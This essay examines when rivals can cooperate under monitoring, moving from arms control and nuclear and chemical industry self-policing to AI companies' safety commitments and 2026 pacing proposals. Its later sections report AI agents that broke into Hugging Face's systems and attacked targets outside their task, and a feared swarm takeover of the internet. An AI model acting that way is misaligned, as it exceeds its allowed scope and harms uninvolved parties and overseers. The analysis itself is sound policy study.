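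In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal only whether B is complying, however much B would gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, A learns of a breach at once and can respond as well as if there had been no agreement. If the model is right, rivals with opposed aims can still make an agreement as long as each can watch the other safely. This would answer the common objection, made in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The model assumes that A has lost no ability to respond, but a state that has closed its own factories may need years to reopen them.

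From outside, a state that refuses inspections to protect its ruler can look much like one that is hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Proving that it had stopped would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end the weapons programmes.

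The trade-off also helps explain which weapons states managed to limit between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the great powers could limit them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so nobody could have policed a limit on military aircraft without inspecting the factories. Britain opposed such inspections, partly because they would have revealed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

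Good design can sometimes reduce the risk that inspections expose military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that INF inspectors could go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

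### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons are much harder to monitor than missiles. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a dangerous quantity fits in an ordinary building. Satellites can photograph a factory, but the images can't show what is in its tanks.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections, and when it took effect in 1975 it did not require members to report what their laboratories did. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

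The United States could accept these terms because it had little to lose. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. American commanders doubted the weapons' value in battle, and the country could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons might also have let much poorer countries threaten the United States cheaply. The United States therefore preferred to do without them whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union seems to have had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which American restraint gave it no reason to hold back.

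Around 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later estimated that the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured the abandoned American facilities in 1991. Inspections might have corrected this belief much earlier, but might not have changed what the Soviet military wanted.

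In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and nobody could go and check. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day.

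The West learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for fourteen years. Iraq's hidden germ programme also came to light largely because Saddam's son-in-law defected. When members of an agreement have to wait for defectors to expose cheating, a state can cheat for a very long time before the others find out.

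Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns agreements that both parties would prefer to keep, and the Soviet Union never wanted to keep this one. The convention is therefore not a counterexample, even though the rivals signed it without enough monitoring to deter cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, saying that they would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. These objections correspond to the two sides of the trade-off, with the United States this time as the state facing inspection.

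### Who gains more

Mearsheimer's worry about who gains more can stop rivals from signing even an agreement that both expect to keep. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, had already put this worry into a formula, in which the value of a deal to a state is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applies this to a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 0.5 and the state accepts it. If *k* were 0.8, the deal would be worth −3. Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does.

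Concern about the gap also makes agreements harder to enforce. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a party that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. By Grieco's formula, it values this outcome at 5 + 5*k*. Mutual restraint and mutual racing involve no gap, so they are still worth 3 and 1. If *k* is 1, racing alone is worth 10, and the weight each party must put on the next round for restraint to hold rises from 0.5 to 0.78. In the earlier coordination game, racing alone becomes worth 3 + 3*k*. This exceeds the 4 for mutual restraint once *k* is above one third, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

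Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose *k* is 1.5 in the earlier deal, which gives A 10 and B 20. If A and B are the only states, A falls behind by 10 and values the deal at −5. If there are eight more states that gain nothing, and A compares itself with the average of the other nine, which is about 2.2, A is ahead by 7.8. It then values the deal at nearly 22 and signs.

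In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on those assumptions. The obvious weakness in my example is the average, because a state watches a rival that could defeat it far more closely than it watches weaker states. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still matter when a few states dominate.

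The superpowers came about as close as any states have to a world of two, and they still reached agreements, though concern about which side gained more influenced the terms. SALT I left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Congress responded by asking that any future treaty not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union, and SALT II set equal ceilings. Equality was easier to accept because each side could already destroy the other, so a small lead in numbers was worth little. Rivals would find a gap harder to accept if the lead they were competing for might be decisive.

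### Did revulsion restrain them?

Some scholars think calculation explains only part of this restraint. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo, a shared sense that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong, helped keep the United States from using them after 1945. Her best evidence comes from wars against countries that could not retaliate in kind. The United States lost about 58,000 people in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon. In 1953 President Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles agreed that they would have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that they already saw it as an obstacle.

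An egoist would have had reasons for the same restraint. Nuclear attacks on North Vietnam could have brought in China or the Soviet Union, alarmed American allies and encouraged other countries to build bombs. Surveys also suggest that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is weaker than a taboo should be. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

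Self-interest explains the history of poison gas somewhat better. In the Second World War the European armies held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia shortly before, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran and the Kurds. In each case the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with.

Revulsion is a poor explanation for the limits on owning these weapons, though it may have helped prevent their use. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention calls the use of germ weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", yet the Soviet government signed the convention and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Its elaborate lies about the programme suggest that it expected other governments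 to be disgusted. A taboo can therefore make discovery more damaging, even for a government that does not share it, but only if somebody can discover the breach.

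## Self-policing in nuclear power and in the chemical industry

Companies can usually inspect each other more safely than rival armies can, because an inspection may expose a factory's trade secrets but does not make it easier to attack. Companies still need a reason to inspect and a way to punish violations. Nash has pointed out that trade associations have taken on this job only in industries that the public and the government distrust. The American nuclear power and chemical industries did so after disasters. Most observers consider the reactor operators' effort a success, but the best-known study of the chemical makers' scheme found that its members reduced pollution no faster than other companies.

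### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 part of the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nine months later the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is named for the lesson the companies drew from the accident. Voters and officials hardly distinguish one company's reactors from another's, so an accident at the worst plant could close the best one. A 1975 law also ties the companies together financially. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay.

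Suppose there are 26 operators, and a serious accident anywhere would cost each of them 1,000. One operator can save 15 a year by skimping on safety, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. The added risk costs that operator 10 a year on average, so it skimps and gains 5. The other 25 operators lose 10 each, or 250 in all. Inspecting the careless plant might cost 100 a year. No single operator would pay that to save 10, but the 25 could split the bill, pay 4 each and still come out ahead. A small penalty is enough, since anything above 5 a year makes skimping unprofitable.

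INPO's members pay according to how many reactors they own. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's inspections. About 20 inspectors, some from INPO's permanent staff and the rest on loan from other companies, spend two weeks at each site every two years, watching operators at work and testing them on simulators. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

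The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) never shows the public the grades it gives nuclear plants. Once a year, its president reads out every site's grade to the chief executives in a private meeting, and anyone whose plant got a 4, a poor grade, has to explain it to the others on the spot. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the operators own jointly, also sees the grades and charges well-graded plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none has ever tried.

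The final threat is action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO meets NRC officials four times a year and tells them about serious problems at particular plants.

The industry's rate of radiation accidents has fallen to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Following some of INPO's advice also saves operators money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so an operator has reason to avoid one whether or not its rivals are watching.

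### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a chronology of the case, which the utility's president later forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they rated it a 5, and Pate wrote to the company's chairman that standards there were "unacceptably low". He went to Philadelphia the next spring to complain in person, and that autumn the plant's rating improved to a 4. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving the 5, although the oil spill commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown.

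On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Pate's letter identifies the informants as General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, without result. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

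*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown, but Pate himself attributes it to the engineers. The NRC was no more vigilant than INPO, since it had criticised the plant's management in 1986 but let the plant keep running.

INPO had much more effect once the plant was idle. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO inspected again in September 1987 and gave the plant another 5. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board, blaming senior management and calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send the letter to the insurer, the NRC and the other utilities that owned parts of the plant. Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. In March the company announced that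 its chairman would retire. The NRC imposed a record fine of $1.25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC did not let the plant restart until April 1989.

So INPO did act against a member, and the other operators took note. But for more than two years the plant's managers had been unwilling to change, despite INPO's letters and low grades. They lost their jobs only after the regulator had closed the plant and the shutdown was costing its owners money every month.

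### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the companies shared a reputation much as the reactor operators did. Canadian producers launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it compulsory for members.

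The code contained more than 100 management practices, but it did not say how much any company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Companies also graded their own progress. The association expelled nobody, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) called the scheme far-reaching and sophisticated but already identified its collective action problems.

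King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked anyway. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 took part in the code in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from the size of its workforce and its branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

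Responsible Care members were dirtier than similar firms in 1990. In the simpler comparisons they then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That method mostly picks up firms that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test of how long-standing members performed. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the improvement sped up only among firms outside the scheme. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn public attention to the firms that had not joined.

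The study found no sign that the code made its members improve faster. However, it covers only routine emissions, so it cannot show whether members had fewer accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were compared with nonmembers.

### Why a weak scheme suits a dirty firm

A voluntary scheme that does not check its members appeals most to firms with the most to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose outsiders can see only whether a firm belongs. Membership is worth 6 to a dirty firm, which has lawsuits and protests to fear, and 2 to a clean one. Fees and paperwork cost 1. Both join, and the dirty firm gains 5 while the clean one gains 1. If the association checked its members and expelled those that failed, the dirty firm would have to spend another 8 on cleaning up, so it would stay out.

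Without checks, outsiders gradually learn that membership means little. Once membership has lost more than half its value, the clean firm gets less than 1 from it and leaves, while the dirty firm still gets up to 3 and stays.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists three main obstacles to industry self-regulation, among others: free riding, adverse selection (the dirtier firms are the ones drawn to join) and moral hazard (firms join and then don't make the effort). The evidence from the chemical industry's Responsible Care code fits moral hazard better than adverse selection. Its first participants already belonged to the trade association when the code became compulsory, so their dirtiness in 1990 does not show that the code attracted them. King and Lenox looked for an influx of dirty firms afterwards and for clean firms leaving,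 and found neither.

They also noticed that the members were protecting their industry's reputation, not a physical resource. Fishermen who overfish lose their catch, but a chemical company that pollutes loses only if people find out and think worse of the industry. Its trade association can therefore help it by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

From 2005 the American association required outside auditors to certify its members. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same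 years and found no significant effect on accidents either, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have every procedure in place and still pollute as much as before.

### What the reactor operators had that the chemical makers lacked

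| | Reactor operators | Chemical makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another firm's disaster | A share of the damages, and perhaps one's own plant | A worse reputation, and perhaps new rules |
| Number of firms | 26 in 2011 | About 1,500, of which 160 had joined by 1996 |
| Who looked for lapses | Visiting inspectors | The firm itself until 2005, then auditors |
| Competition on price | Weak at first, because most operators were regulated local monopolies | Strong |
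| The state | An agency that could shut a plant | Pollution laws, but no agency behind the code |

The two industries differ in at least five ways, so nobody can say for certain which difference mattered most, but the later history helps a little. Responsible Care's auditors made lapses easier to find without any measurable gain, so inspection probably needs both a demanding standard and a penalty to be effective. Price competition may matter less than it seems, since many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and INPO survived. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports King's view that effective schemes combine impartial checks with outside coercion, either the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups.

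*Changing Business as Usual* is more favorable to Responsible Care, citing research that credits whatever success it had to pressure from executives at leading firms. Executives do seem to dislike embarrassment in front of their peers, but the managers at Philadelphia Electric tolerated it for years.

The leading AI developers are as few in number as the reactor operators but compete at least as hard as the chemical makers, so neither industry is a close precedent for their safety promises.

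### A regulator behind the self-interest

The operators need not have cared about the public to police one another through INPO. They feared losing their plants, so self-interest explains their conduct well. But self-interest does not explain the NRC, and almost every pressure on the operators depended on the state. One company's accident endangered the others largely because a government might respond by closing every reactor, as Germany eventually did after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Even the insurer's leverage comes partly from the state, because the NRC requires operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites.

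The operators were therefore like Kant's devils inside a working state, where each could count on someone else to punish the others. Their example is encouraging for companies under one government that is willing to act, but it is much weaker evidence about how two governments would behave with no regulator above them.

INPO may soon have less of that support. Camacho reports that every American utility with a reactor still belongs to INPO, but only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor has joined its scheme for suppliers. Most of these start-ups have never run a reactor, so they have less to lose from an accident at another company. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections. Its chairman justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, but operators built that culture partly because the NRC might shut them down. Insurers may lead some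 of the start-ups to join, because they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

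## AI companies' separate safety promises since 2023

Unlike the reactor operators, AI companies did not have to fear a regulator, an insurer or one another if they broke their first safety promises. Each company largely decided on its own whether to keep them. A company that cared only about profit could still have had good reasons to make such promises.

### What a company gains by promising restraint

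In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what would lead a purely profit-seeking developer to spend money on safety. They wanted to analyse the worst case, and did not think companies were really so selfish. Such a developer would still want customers, who pay more for products they trust, and would want to avoid lawsuits and burdensome regulation after an accident. It would also have to keep its staff, and employees of technology companies had already shown that they cared about the effects of their work.

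Promising early can also give a company influence over the rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework for handling dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. A company whose practices become law has to change little to comply, while its rivals may have to change more.

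These incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, and many of the people an accident would hurt are not customers. The largest accidents could also cost more than the company is worth. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can lose only a tenth of that amount.

Competition further weakens these promises. Safety work takes time, and the first company to market may win scarce chips and researchers, as well as customers who find it hard to switch. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and her co-authors thought that regulation and liability had made those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also acknowledged that being first may matter less than people assume, since latecomers can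 learn from the leader's mistakes.

### Five factors, then and now

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) was an early attempt to identify when AI companies would cooperate despite competitive pressure. It lists five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone holds back, a small loss for a company that holds back when others don't, a small gain for a company that races while others hold back, and a large loss if everyone races.

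In the earlier coordination game, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each developer, mutual racing 2, racing alone 3 and restraint alone 0. Restraint was therefore the better choice only if a developer was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would also show restraint. Raising either payoff from restraint or lowering either payoff from racing by one point reduces that threshold to one half.

Two of the factors have improved since 2019. More people inside the companies now fear an uncontrolled race, as the employees' statement of July 2026 showed, so they see more value in mutual restraint and more harm in mutual racing. Trust has not improved as much, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell how well its rivals are controlling their risks.

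The other two factors have probably become worse. In 2019 Askell and her co-authors could still call a race with a definite finish speculative, but they warned that very fast progress would in effect have companies playing a single game instead of a repeated one. By 2026 Anthropic's policy included a danger threshold for models that could replace all its researchers or help to double the pace of AI progress. A company that reached that point first might pull further ahead every month, which would make racing alone more rewarding and leave a company that held back alone further behind. If the payoff for racing alone in the coordination game rises from 3 to 4, restraint is no longer the better choice, even for a company that fully trusts the others to hold back.

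### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

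*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive audit of those commitments. The team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

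| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best where the promise suited them anyway. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.)

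A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have selfish reasons to guard their model weights, and a full account of how they do it would help thieves, so they probably do more than they disclose. A high score doesn't show that a promise changed a company's behavior, because the company may have done the same things without promising anything. Downs and his co-authors raised the same problem about compliance with treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did within about six months of making a promise, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise had any effect.

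At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made a stronger promise. Each agreed to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, but each company sets its own limits and nobody enforces them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by early 2026.

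### The escape clause

Some of the frameworks allow exceptions when a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. But OpenAI wrote when it announced the revision that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

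Under its own conditions, OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

A careful company has good reason to want such a clause, because without one a rival can ignore safety and take the company's customers while it waits. In the coordination game, a company that shows restraint while its rival races gets 0. If the clause lets it notice and respond soon enough to get 1 instead, it needs to be only one-half sure that the rival will show restraint, rather than two-thirds sure. A company that could respond instantly would get 2, the same as if it had raced from the start, so it would risk nothing by promising. More companies will make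 promises with such a clause. If all of them did, and each could see what the others were doing, their clauses would work rather like tit for tat.

But the clause also ties every promise to the least careful rival. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and that companies A and B are at 80 while C is at 30. Under OpenAI's conditions, A and B could each drop to 31 if they judged that this added little to the overall risk. They could not go lower, so safeguards would not keep falling, but A and B would then protect the public hardly more than C, which may have promised nothing. The danger grows with the number of companies. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to maintain comparable safeguards, there is a 41% chance that at least one will not. Unlike tit for tat, OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

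The condition about overall risk could prevent much of this, depending on the kind of harm. A terrorist who wants help making a virus will use the least protected model, so weakening a second model may add little danger. With loss of control, by contrast, each carelessly built system adds its own risk. If each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of five independent systems does so is nearly 10%. OpenAI's condition should therefore rule out many relaxations that would make loss of control more likely, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and would do so while losing business to the rival.

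### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed a danger threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models improve faster than its safeguards.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. To reach the third level, it developed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and began using them in May 2025. That month it also relaxed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded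 one.

The higher levels would have been much harder to reach. Anthropic cites a report in which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". On 24 February 2026, before its models had reached those levels, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause.

| Version | Anthropic's promise | Exception for rivals |
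|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2024 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A rival passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 2026 | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if needed to match rivals that all have strong safeguards | No promise to delay in other cases |

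Anthropic's policy now promises delay only for its most capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Waiting hurts Anthropic least in this situation, and a selfish company that feared losing control of its model might wait without a promise. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. This second promise does offer restraint in return for restraint, but it no longer applies if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too.

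Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point has also changed. The company used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the strict safeguards and is now a reason not to adopt them.

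### The defence and the critics

Anthropic's main defence is that its promise could not solve a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

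The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to play down what its models could do, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold might have forced a pause, and the evidence was often unclear enough to allow this. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.

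In place of its pledge to pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the limits of a promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

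They also raise several objections. Because a pause would have been expensive, other companies and governments would have had reason to take it as a sincere warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the model stays on sale will not have the same effect. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding risk reports. If the problem is collective action, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation than it has.

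The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. If rivals draw the same conclusion, Anthropic will find it harder to convince them that it would keep a future promise to hold back.

Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would have done little to slow its rivals. But this defence implies that the company would keep the promise only while doing so did not harm its interests too much. Anthropic changed its obligations before it would have had to break them, as Canada did when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

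Outside reviewers cannot yet fill the gap. Anthropic commits to an outside review only when a report covers its most capable models and omits important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says outside testers cannot change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults testers find. The new laws give governments some leverage, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal duties, which may help them keep their more ambitious promises voluntary.

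### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI's safety framework led it to pause some of its work. After testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

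These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. It also had selfish reasons to be careful. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a second breach by a stronger model could have been much worse for OpenAI's business.

The interruption was short. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Two days later, and less than four weeks after the first warning, it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The framework allowed this because it required adequate safeguards but let OpenAI decide whether they were adequate. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The 2025 version had said that the company expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level,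 but OpenAI announced the rewrite only after it had concluded that Astra might already have reached it.

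## The attempt at a joint slowdown among AI companies in 2026

When OpenAI paused work on Astra, it risked letting its rivals overtake it. None of the companies would run that risk if they all slowed down together, and in 2026 their leaders began to discuss doing so. By early December the heads of four leading developers had publicly backed a slower pace. Two of those companies had let in outside evaluators, and one had delayed its next model. But none had publicly promised the others to slow down by a specific amount, partly because such a promise might be illegal.

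### What the companies promised

Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that by the end of June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify. Aumann's doubt about declarations of restraint applies here too, because a company that only wanted its rivals to stop could make the same offer.

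*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and to let outsiders verify it.

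Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) eight days later. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had since become convinced that companies should slow down, because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

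The parts of Amodei's plan depended on others to different degrees. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress depended on the other companies in democratic countries, and partly on governments to remove legal obstacles. Amodei could only urge governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were, rather than halting training.

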